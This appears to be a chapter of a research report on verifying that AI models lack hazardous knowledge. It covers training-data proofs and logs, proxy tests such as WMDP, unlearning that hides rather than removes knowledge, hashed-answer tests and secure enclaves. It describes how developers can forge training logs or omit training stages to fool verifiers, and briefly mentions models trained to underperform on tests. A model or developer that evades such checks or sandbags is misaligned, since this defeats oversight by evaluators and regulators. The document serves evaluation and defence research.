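Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to training logs. A log lists the batches and the parameters after each step, and a verifier checks it by repeating some steps, allowing for small discrepancies because computers round numbers slightly differently. A developer with a genuine log can therefore replace the batches that contain an unwanted record with others that produce nearly the same parameters, and leave the rest of the log unchanged. Someone who stole the model would struggle to fake a whole log, but its developer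 already has one and needs to change only a few entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it followed a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

Thudi and colleagues' experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes led to parameters only about 10⁻⁶ away from the originals. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that this is not close enough. They found that the published forgeries often produced discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a training step, so a verifier who sets the tolerance accordingly would detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly chosen substitute is extremely unlikely to match unless someone engineers the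 data. Logs are therefore better evidence than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggests, but this does not help an evaluator who has only the weights.

If training with and without a dangerous document can produce the same model, a truthful record that the document was absent does not prove that the model is ignorant of its contents. Such an exact match is unlikely when the document contains a fact that nobody could guess. The model is more likely to learn the fact from another document or infer it.

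### Proofs about training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and the parameters saved at intervals during training. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data, determines both the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the data. Changing one bit of the data changes the whole order, so the developer cannot easily invent a second dataset that fits the same model.

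A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. By testing for this effect in 1% of the records, the verifier can also detect that the developer skipped data it claims to have used. These checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

A developer that claims its model lacks hazardous knowledge may have trained it on data that it did not report. The verifier cannot test for memorisation of passages that nobody has disclosed. Rerunning a segment of the training would reveal undeclared data used in it, but rerunning every segment costs too much. The main experiment by Choi and colleagues had 18 segments. If only one contained undeclared text, a verifier who reran two at random would have a one-in-nine chance of choosing it. Large additions cause a suspicious jump in the model's parameters, which the verifier can use to decide which segments to rerun. Choi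 and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma record every training step instead. A program on the developer's computers fingerprints each batch and the parameters before and after it, then links the entries in a signed chain so that later changes can be detected. It also replays randomly chosen steps, 1% of them in the experiments. This made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion parameters. A verifier can then ask whether the developer used a given piece of training data or left it out.

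An evaluator who wants to confirm that a particular dangerous paper was absent from the training data needs to query the training records for it. Somebody must supply either the paper or a fingerprint calculated from it by someone who had a copy. Fingerprints match only identical text, so a fingerprint query would miss a paraphrase.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust a program on the developer's computers. Such a proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data involved. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), work on applying these proofs to training is just beginning to produce prototypes. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, the 18,000 steps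 of Choi and colleagues' main experiment would take half a year, even if their language model were as small as the image network. Liu and Sharma cite a more optimistic paper from June 2026, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving a finished model's performance instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. From benchmarks of the system's components, they estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This method tests the model's knowledge, and the auditor has to show the developer the texts. For hazardous subjects, those texts would be reference data.

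Other proposals build verification into hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, which a verifier could compare with the developer's account of the training. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can observe the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip and sign statements about them. They are confident that some version would work but expect early versions to compromise on security.

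### Who decides what was hazardous

Even a perfect proof of training shows only which documents a developer used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*", and for hazardous knowledge those claims are about what the documents contain. Similarly, a food inspector checking for almonds can use an invoice for marzipan only if they know that marzipan is made from almonds.

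An evaluator who knows no biology can confirm that the developer ran a particular filter, but cannot judge whether the filter was good. Judging that requires labelled examples, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, to calculate the filter's recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches.

Suppose a collection of 200 million documents included 10,000 hazardous ones, and the filter caught 98% of them. The other 200 remain, and an accurate training record lists them among the ordinary documents. An evaluator reading documents at random would have to read about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding one, and would also have to recognise it as hazardous. A classifier would make the search faster, but the evaluator would need hazardous examples to train it or would have to trust a classifier trained by someone else.

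Training records are better evidence when the excluded category has a public definition, as viral proteins did for Maiwald and colleagues. An evaluator with the records and the public protein database could confirm that a model was not trained on any listed viral protein, without deciding which proteins are dangerous. A developer could also train only on a narrow, plainly harmless collection, such as children's stories. The evaluator would then check that every document belongs to that collection, which requires no knowledge of weapons.

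General-purpose models don't fit either case well, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, and hazardous knowledge includes parts of ordinary science. Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every worrying capability in advance. If they are right, it would also be hard to specify a filter that covers them all.

### Facts inferred from harmless data

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless puzzles in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five hidden cities identified only by meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No example named the hidden cities, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. When asked directly which city a label stood for, the model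 answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about a hidden city's country and its food.

In another puzzle, the model saw only the results of individual coin flips. It had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, which requires at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. Other models inferred simple mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could write down the formula.

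GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had made the inference during training rather than when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles that both models attempted.

These results fall far short of showing that a model could infer how to make a weapon. The models trained on thousands of examples designed for each puzzle and were unreliable on the harder ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make safety-relevant inferences of this kind. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) also cast doubt on models' ability to derive new knowledge from facts learned in training. Both papers studied models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about what current models cannot do.

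Later experiments found that models also infer things about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code could report that it writes insecure code. In another experiment it describes, a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began behaving as if it lived in that century.

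Unlearning research has found a simpler version of the problem. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model seemed to forget that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. But it still knew that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which makes the forgotten fact easy to guess. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter standard. If *K* is the set of facts a model retains and *k* is the fact it should lose, deep unlearning requires that

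*K* ⊬ *k*,

meaning that nobody can deduce *k* from *K* by a given set of rules. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that common tests of unlearning overlook this.

An evaluator could apply the same standard to filtered training data, but would have to know *k* to check whether the remaining documents imply it. The evaluator could instead ask the model a question whose answer is *k*, but that also requires reference data. A truthful training record is the same whether or not the model has inferred *k*, so by premise 1 an evaluator cannot use the record to verify that the model lacks *k*.

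A model can also pick up traits from text that doesn't mention them. In work summarised by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers, sometimes developed the same obsession. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the effect in ordinary paraphrases, where a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points even though the passages were unrelated to them. The first paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning technique, and the second paper's evidence comes only from pairs of the same model. Both papers concern preferences and do not show that hazardous facts can spread this way, but they give evaluators a reason to want records of where training text came from, since inspecting the text would not reveal the traits it passes on.

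### Incomplete and dishonest records

A signed training record can be false even if nobody has altered it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each training step to the documents used, and notes that checks on the ledger can show that the entries are intact but not that the training happened as recorded. A developer can also leave out an earlier stage. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains a model first on private data and then on the approved collection. The record of the second stage may be accurate, but the model keeps whatever it learned in the first. Records of earlier training can also be missing without any intent to deceive, as when a company starts from another company's finished model and has no access to that model's training records.

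The verifier can close this gap by requiring a record that starts from random parameters and checking the steps that follow. How well this works depends on the verifier's ability to catch invented steps. According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers found ways to fake the logs of one early scheme with fewer resources than honest training requires. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. That may be reasonable for a scientific leaderboard, their intended use, but it is a lot to assume about a company or government with a strong reason to cheat.

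Some training is also hard to record this way. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which produces signed lists of the data and settings used to train a model, so far handles only tables and images. For models trained without such a system, the evaluator has only the records the developer happened to keep.

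Checking the records can expose sensitive material. Choi and colleagues' verifier receives all the training data, including any hazardous documents that the filter missed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only fingerprints and running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and that stores nothing afterwards. This protects the developer's data, but the verifier cannot tell from a fingerprint whether a document was hazardous.

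### What records can replace

Training records can replace a test of knowledge when the permitted data are clearly defined, the records cover all of training, and the permitted data do not imply the withheld facts. The last condition is most likely to hold when the permitted data have little to do with the hazardous subject, as with a model trained only on children's stories.

Reliable records can establish that a developer trained a general-purpose model only on data that passed a certain filter. To conclude that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, the evaluator has to rely on the people who specified the filter, and they needed examples of what it should remove. The evaluator may be able to avoid holding hazardous material, but only because someone else holds it. If those people destroy their examples, nobody can measure the filter's recall again. If specialists later realise that a published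 paper is dangerous, someone needs a copy to find out which models learned from it.

Records are most useful alongside a test, because they can help explain a low score. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their hardware might be able to verify that nobody trained a model to do badly on tests, although they expect this to be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets. An evaluator with such a record could trust a low score more, but would still need the test's questions and answers to obtain one.

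## Proxy tests and the knowledge they leave out

A proxy test checks whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge by asking about a safer, related subject, so the questions need not contain that knowledge. Ski instructors similarly watch a stranger on a gentle slope before letting them try a steep one. Someone who keeps falling on the gentle slope almost certainly can't ski the steep one, but staying upright doesn't show that they can.

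The inference from a low proxy score has two premises:

1. The model lacks the proxy knowledge.
2. A model with the hazardous knowledge would also have the proxy knowledge.
3. Therefore the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

The test score bears only on the first premise. The second is a claim about how two kinds of knowledge go together, and in practice it is a matter of degree. The evaluator needs

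P(low proxy score | model has the hazardous knowledge)

to be small. As with proxies for race, only someone who has measured both can check this.

### Building the WMDP benchmark

The best-known proxy test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). When Li and colleagues created it, each of the tests developers had built covered only a few specific routes to harm, and developers kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop better safeguards. A public collection of the most dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard and took their questions from the middle one.

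| Hazard level | Biology | Computer security | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | General biology | General computer security | Models should keep it |
| Middle | Expert-level virology | Groundwork for finding software flaws | Source of the questions |
| High | Instructions for a weapon | Ability to attack critical infrastructure | Left out of the benchmark |

Proxy questions can test knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something dangerous. These three relations give different degrees of support for inferring that a model without the proxy knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. If a weapon cannot work without a certain component, a model that knows nothing about the component cannot explain the whole weapon. Precursors are weaker evidence, because a model might have memorised a finished procedure without learning the research that led to it. Neighbouring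 subjects are weaker still, because their only link to the dangerous knowledge is that they tend to appear in the same books and papers.

The finished benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions that the attacker would need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.

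In a separate review for sensitive information, experts flagged questions they considered too revealing, and Li and colleagues immediately excluded them. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publication complied with United States export controls, which cover technical information about arms and about goods with both civilian and military uses.

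Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon.

### The withheld questions

Li and colleagues kept the 122 biology questions removed in the review as a private test of especially hazardous knowledge. They tested one model, Zephyr-7B, on both the public and the private questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the private ones was similar both times. They concluded that the public test is a reasonable proxy for the more dangerous knowledge.

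This is the right kind of check because it compares the two sets of questions both before and after the intervention. But it involved only one model and one method of unlearning. With 122 questions, each private score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate amount of surviving dangerous knowledge. The private questions were also multiple-choice and written for the same benchmark, so they could test whether the model had lost some sensitive facts, but not whether it could still give instructions for a weapon.

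The evidence that the public test works therefore came from people who held the hazardous questions. Anyone can download WMDP and repeat the public half of the experiment, but repeating the comparison requires the 122 questions. If Li and colleagues had destroyed them after publishing, nobody could use them to check whether the proxy also holds for newer models or other unlearning methods. A proxy test can let most evaluators work without hazardous questions, but somebody still needs them to validate the proxy.

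### How an intervention can break a proxy

An example shows why validating a proxy test once may not be enough. Suppose that knowledge of chess endgames were dangerous, so an evaluator tests models on openings instead. To validate this proxy, the evaluator tests 200 models, half of which know endgames, on both openings and endgames. A developer then tries to make the 100 models that know endgames forget them, using a forget set of books about openings.

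| | Fail the openings test | Pass the openings test |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, know endgames | 5 | 95 |
| Before unlearning, do not know endgames | 90 | 10 |
| After unlearning, still know endgames | 87 | 3 |
| After unlearning, no longer know endgames | 10 | 0 |

Before unlearning, 90% of the models ignorant of endgames failed the openings test, compared with 5% of those that knew them. A failure was therefore

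90% ÷ 5% = 18

times as likely from an ignorant model, which made the test good evidence. After unlearning, all 10 ignorant models fail, but so do 87 of the 90 that still know endgames, or about 97%. The ratio drops to

100% ÷ 97% ≈ 1.03,

and a failure now says almost nothing about endgames. An evaluator who relied on the earlier validation would declare 97 models safe, and 87 of them would still have the dangerous knowledge.

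The proxy worked at first because a model's knowledge of openings and its knowledge of endgames both depended on how much chess text it was trained on. It stopped working when the developer removed one kind of knowledge without the other. (Using neighbourhood as a proxy for race fails for a related reason when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently.) If the developer had instead trained new models without any chess text, both kinds of knowledge would probably have been missing and the proxy would still have worked.

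WMDP is vulnerable to this problem because the usual interventions draw on the same material as the test. Li and colleagues did not use the questions for unlearning, but their biology forget set contained the scientific papers they had used to write them. O'Brien and colleagues took the key terms for their data filter from the same papers. Results on the private questions are some evidence that RMU also reduced more dangerous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, but a filter built from those papers would need its own comparison.

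The opposite error is also possible if an intervention removes the dangerous knowledge but leaves the proxy knowledge intact, as could happen with Maiwald and colleagues' narrow filters. The evaluator would then raise a false alarm, which is less dangerous but might lead the developer to discard a safeguard that works.

### When unlearning removes too much

A developer can make a proxy test more reliable by removing a subject broadly, but this destroys more harmless knowledge. RMU already destroyed some in the original experiments. Zephyr-7B's score on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but its score on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The loss barely showed in the model's average across a general exam of 57 subjects, which fell by one point.

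Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched systematically for such losses. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set does not answer. The last condition matters because a bad answer to a question about the forgotten material would mean that the unlearning had worked.

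A language model wrote harmless questions about keywords extracted from the forget set. After invalid questions and questions whose answers were in the forget set were discarded, 105 remained for the model treated with RMU. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards, and 45.7% of the answers received the lowest grade, typically because they were incomplete or gibberish. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

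Ko and colleagues then trained another model to search for questions that made the unlearned model fail. Of the 75 questions they kept for RMU, 98.7% received the lowest grade. The same model's scores on four general benchmarks had changed little, so standard tests can miss serious damage. The 98.7% figure does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the search rewarded questions that produced failures.

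The damage was hard to repair. In experiments with a different unlearning method and a forget set of harmful requests, Ko and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the questions it had failed. One version of this repair brought back harmful answers to 10% of the test requests, and another to 90%. They also added the failed questions to the material that the model should keep and repeated the unlearning from the start. This did not bring back the harmful answers, but after each of three rounds a new search found questions on which the model failed at least 87% of the time.

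These failures complicate the first premise of the proxy inference. A model that writes gibberish whenever virology comes up will do badly on a virology test even if its parameters still contain the answers. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the answers often remain after RMU. A low proxy score can therefore mean that the model has stopped working properly on the subject.

A developer judged by a proxy score also has an incentive to remove too much middle-level knowledge, since doing so can improve the score even if the most dangerous knowledge remains. The model would then be less useful to virologists and security professionals. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users access to the original model, which means keeping a model with the hazardous knowledge.

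### Questions that models can guess

A proxy test must also measure knowledge of the proxy subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Their unfiltered model got about 50% right, only about 4 points better than a rule that requires no biology.

The wording of a question can reveal its answer too. An appendix to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a question about a software-testing tool's "max_len" option, where the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The appendix examines 28 questions on computer security to find out why an attack on an unlearned model raised its accuracy on only some of them. The correct answer was the longest choice in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in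 only 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the gain in accuracy may come from a recovered ability to guess rather than from recovered knowledge.

Shortcuts usually cause false alarms, but they also make scores near 25% harder to interpret. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology but could still read and compare answers might well score above 25% by using shortcuts. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, well below the score from always choosing the longest answer. RMU may have disrupted how the model processed the questions as well as what it knew, which would fit the gibberish that Ko and colleagues observed. Small models may also be poor at using shortcuts, so the score alone does not show which explanation is correct.

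O'Brien and colleagues designed two subsets of the biology questions to limit such guessing. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. This left 868 of the 1,273 questions, so almost a third had been guessable. The second subset has 1,076 questions. The model never sees the options together, and the scoring corrects for the length of each answer.

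Dropping every item that models can answer from the options alone may discard some good questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of answering such items. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three do not break down naturally, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and answer correctly, which requires some knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to reconstruct the missing question, and flags a shortcut only if they choose the right option but reconstruct the wrong question.

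Any evaluator can make these repairs, because they require only the public questions. The repairs improve the measurement of proxy knowledge but do not show whether that knowledge still correlates with hazardous knowledge. The repaired set is no longer the one that Li and colleagues validated, so it would make sense to compare it with the private questions again.

### What current scores show

Scores have risen a great deal since Li and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, when GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) compares several newer models, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives results from August.

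| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 82.2% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

Meta cites an expert baseline of about 60% on a subset of the questions, so these models know the middle-level material better than the experts did. The newer models' scores are also so close that the biology and computer security tests can hardly rank them. They score much lower on VCT, the virology test of practical laboratory knowledge. Muse Spark Contemplating, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 46.9% and 51.9% in Meta's tests, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% in SpaceXAI's.

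A test that every capable model passes can still help verify ignorance. The high scores are a positive control, because they show that current models with ordinary training usually have the proxy knowledge. If a similar model scored 30% after data filtering, something would clearly have changed. The evaluator would still have to rule out hidden knowledge, and would learn little about harder material.

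High scores also do not show how dangerous a model is. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark Contemplating differ by only 0.3 points on the biology questions. SpaceXAI placed Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but Meta could not rule out that its model posed a high risk in biology or chemistry before safeguards. Both conclusions could be correct because the companies used different thresholds and additional tests, but the proxy score did not determine either one.

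### Why scores from separate tests do not add up

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator cannot validly combine a model's WMDP score with a refusal rate from one test and a harmfulness rating from another, because the scores usually come from different models and procedures and use different scales. If the tests were not designed to share a scale, no later adjustment can put their scores on one.

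Even two knowledge tests can be hard to compare. In the statistical model that Jin and colleagues use, a language model's chance of answering a four-option question correctly is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 0 has a 62.5% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and about an 80% chance on one of difficulty −1. It would therefore get very different scores on two tests, although its knowledge had not changed. Evaluators can correct for difficulty if the tests share some questions, which Jin and colleagues propose to keep as anchors whenever they replace the others. So far they have tried this only on simulated data.

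Scores also differ because evaluators treat refusals differently. Jin and colleagues count an empty or unreadable reply as a wrong answer, while Meta removes refusals before calculating accuracy. A model that declines 20 of 100 questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly would score 72% by the first rule and 90% by the second. The first rule is riskier for showing that a model lacks knowledge, because it makes a model that refuses look like one that does not know.

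FUSE measures knowledge, resistance to persuasion and the harmfulness of answers in a single procedure. Jin and colleagues used it to test 12 commercial models with 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same estimated knowledge, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting repeated attempts to obtain harmful help, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Part of this gap came from the service around the model. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of the turns, probably because of a filter, and FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. When Jin and colleagues excluded conversations without a visible reply, Claude Opus 4's score fell to 72.8. A refusal score can therefore depend heavily on a company's filters and provide very little information about what its model knows.

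FUSE's knowledge test is largely a proxy, because only 304 of its 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. The rest cover the science that someone would need first. Jin and colleagues found that the two sets of scores ranked the 12 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. Eleven of the 12 models were less accurate on the hazard-specific questions than on the full test.

The correlation is good evidence that general science is a usable proxy among ordinary commercial models. The evidence is weaker for biology, because 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry. As in the first half of the chess example, models with more training and greater capability tend to know more of everything, so their scores on related subjects rise together. The correlation does not show what would happen if a developer removed a model's knowledge of one subject and left the other.

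### Where a proxy is enough

The strongest argument for proxy tests is that they can be public. Li and colleagues published their questions and answers, so anyone can grade a model without being an expert. Publication also let other researchers find that the questions were guessable and that RMU had hidden knowledge instead of removing it. A secret test can have the same faults for years if its owner does not notice them. Public questions also let evaluators at different companies repeat one another's measurements, if they agree on details such as how to treat refusals.

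A well-chosen proxy adds little danger. Li and colleagues judged their biology questions unlikely to add significant risk, and left out some areas they thought unsafe even to list. This protection depends on the reviewers' judgement, and they had to know enough to recognise a dangerous question. Private tests of the hazard itself are also incomplete. If such a test covers only a few routes to a weapon, a model can fail it and still have knowledge of another route.

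However, publishing a proxy test gives developers a fixed target. The questions and answers may be in a model's training data, so a high score can reflect memory of the test. A developer can also remove only the knowledge the test covers, either deliberately or because the forget set comes from the same papers. Keeping the questions private would reduce both problems but give up much of the openness that makes a proxy attractive.

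The evidence supports using a proxy for routine screening and for comparing models whose hazardous knowledge nobody has tried to limit. To verify that an intervention removed hazardous knowledge, an evaluator needs a comparison between the proxy and a test of the hazardous knowledge itself, made on models after that kind of intervention. One trusted body could make the comparison and publish only the result, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 questions. It would have to keep the questions and repeat the comparison when developers adopt a substantially different method.

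## Testing without revealing the reference data

A proxy test uses safer questions so that most evaluators never see the dangerous ones. An evaluator can also ask the dangerous questions but limit who can read the answers. A website, for example, can check a password without storing it, because it stores only a scrambled version and compares that with each attempt, scrambled in the same way. If evaluators could check a model's answers like this, the tester, the developer and the public could all do without the hazardous knowledge. That would count against premise 3, that no substitute gives the same assurance as a direct check.

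### Hashed answers

In 2023 Bricman proposed publishing tests on sensitive subjects with the questions readable and the answers scrambled by a cryptographic hash. A hash is a kind of fingerprint, which can also identify documents in a developer's training records. Even a slightly different text produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from its hash. Companies use lists of hashes in a similar way to search for illegal images.

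Imagine that facts about Charles Darwin's voyage around the world were dangerous, and that three historians who knew them wanted to help test AI models. Under Bricman's protocol, the historians and an auditor would take these steps.

1. Each historian writes questions and answers, hashes every answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the readable questions and the hashed answers.
2. The auditor sends each historian the questions that the other two wrote, without the hashes.
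3. The historians answer the questions they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and return their answers in hashed form.
4. The auditor drops every question that too few historians answered or on which their hashes differ, and publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The auditor might see something like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

| Question | Historian 1 | Historian 2 | Historian 3 | Decision |
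|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ship carried Darwin? (One word, small letters) | 4e81 | 4e81 | 4e81 | Keep |
| Why did Darwin join the voyage? | b07c | 19da | 6f35 | Drop |
| What was the name of the ship's cook? | d2a9 | blank | blank | Drop |

All three historians answered "beagle" to the first question, so their hashes match. They may well agree about the second question, but each worded the answer differently, so those hashes don't match. After publication, anyone can ask a model the first question, hash the reply together with the question, and compare the result with 4e81. If the model replies "victory", the tester learns that this is wrong but not what the right answer is.

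The auditor never reads an answer and needs no knowledge of Darwin, because agreement among the historians replaces the auditor's judgement. The historians, however, know the answers throughout. If all three made the same mistake, the auditor would publish it, and the test would later mark correct answers wrong.

Hashing shortens the time anyone has to keep a readable copy. Once the auditor has published the hashes, the historians could destroy their notes, and evaluators could still give the same test to every later model. This is an exception to the claim that someone must keep the knowledge, but it covers only the questions already in the test. Somebody would have to know the answers again to correct a mistake, write new questions or decide whether an unexpected reply is right.

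Unexpected replies are a serious problem when the aim is to show that a model lacks knowledge. A model that answers "HMS Beagle" fails the first question, because its hash is completely different from that of "beagle". Bricman therefore asks experts to choose questions with narrow, unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. Suppose that a model knows 60% of the answers but words only half of those exactly as the experts did. Its score would be

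0.6 × 0.5 = 30%,

and the evaluator would think it knew half as much as it does. A hash also can't check an explanation or a laboratory procedure, since two experts would hardly ever write one identically.

The answers must also be hard to guess. If a question had a yes-or-no answer, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that make one core of an ordinary processor take about a minute per answer. This slows honest evaluators too, and checking a model's answers to 1,000 questions would keep one core busy for almost 17 hours. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still get it right once in many attempts, and anyone could then use the published hash to confirm that answer. Bricman accepts this risk and aims only to make guessing less attractive than other ways of finding the answers.

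A developer can run a hashed test in private and report a false score. Bricman says the test is therefore useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do, and hopes that cryptographic proofs will one day let developers prove their scores. The test, like any set of questions, also cannot ensure that the model answers honestly.

Questions are harder to hide than answers because the model has to read them, and readable questions can draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman cites a report about a terrorist group that took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how simple they were to produce. Visibly hiding the answers may also make people more curious about them. One remedy Bricman considers is mixing the sensitive questions with many less sensitive ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10 questions out of 100 are sensitive,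 a model that knows only those 10 answers scores 10% and looks ignorant, while a model that knows only the other 90 scores 90% and looks dangerous. Bricman thinks such extreme cases may be very unlikely but acknowledges that adding less sensitive questions makes the test less informative.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

The evaluator can keep the questions secret too if the model answers them inside a computer that neither the evaluator nor the model's developer can look into. Secure enclaves can provide such a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists enclave products from AMD, Intel, ARM and Amazon, among others.

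*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains enclaves as protection against the owner of a rented computer. Cloud customers normally have to trust the cloud company not to read their data and to run the program they asked for.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so company staff who examined the memory would find only encrypted data. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software can read the key.

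To show which program is running, the chip produces a signed report, a process known as attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing, and publishes a certificate that vouches for it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. Before sending any data, a customer checks that

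- the signature comes from a genuine chip;
- the report contains a number that the customer has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new;
- the hashes match those of the software the customer expects.

The last check is useful only if the customer knows which software the hash belongs to, because a hash alone shows that the enclave is running a fixed program but not what the program does. The programmers therefore publish the source code and make sure it compiles to exactly the same file for everyone. Customers can then compile it and compare the hashes themselves, or rely on someone who has. If the program has been substituted, one honest person who finds the mismatch can expose it.

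Enclaves still require trust. The chip manufacturer keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so nobody else can rebuild them. The protection also fails if the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together against the customer. Trask and colleagues argue that customers can have very high confidence in an enclave if they think such collusion is unlikely.

An AI test has to protect two customers from each other and from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could agree on a short program, check that an enclave is running it, and send it their bank balances. The enclave would output who is richer, delete everything and shut down.

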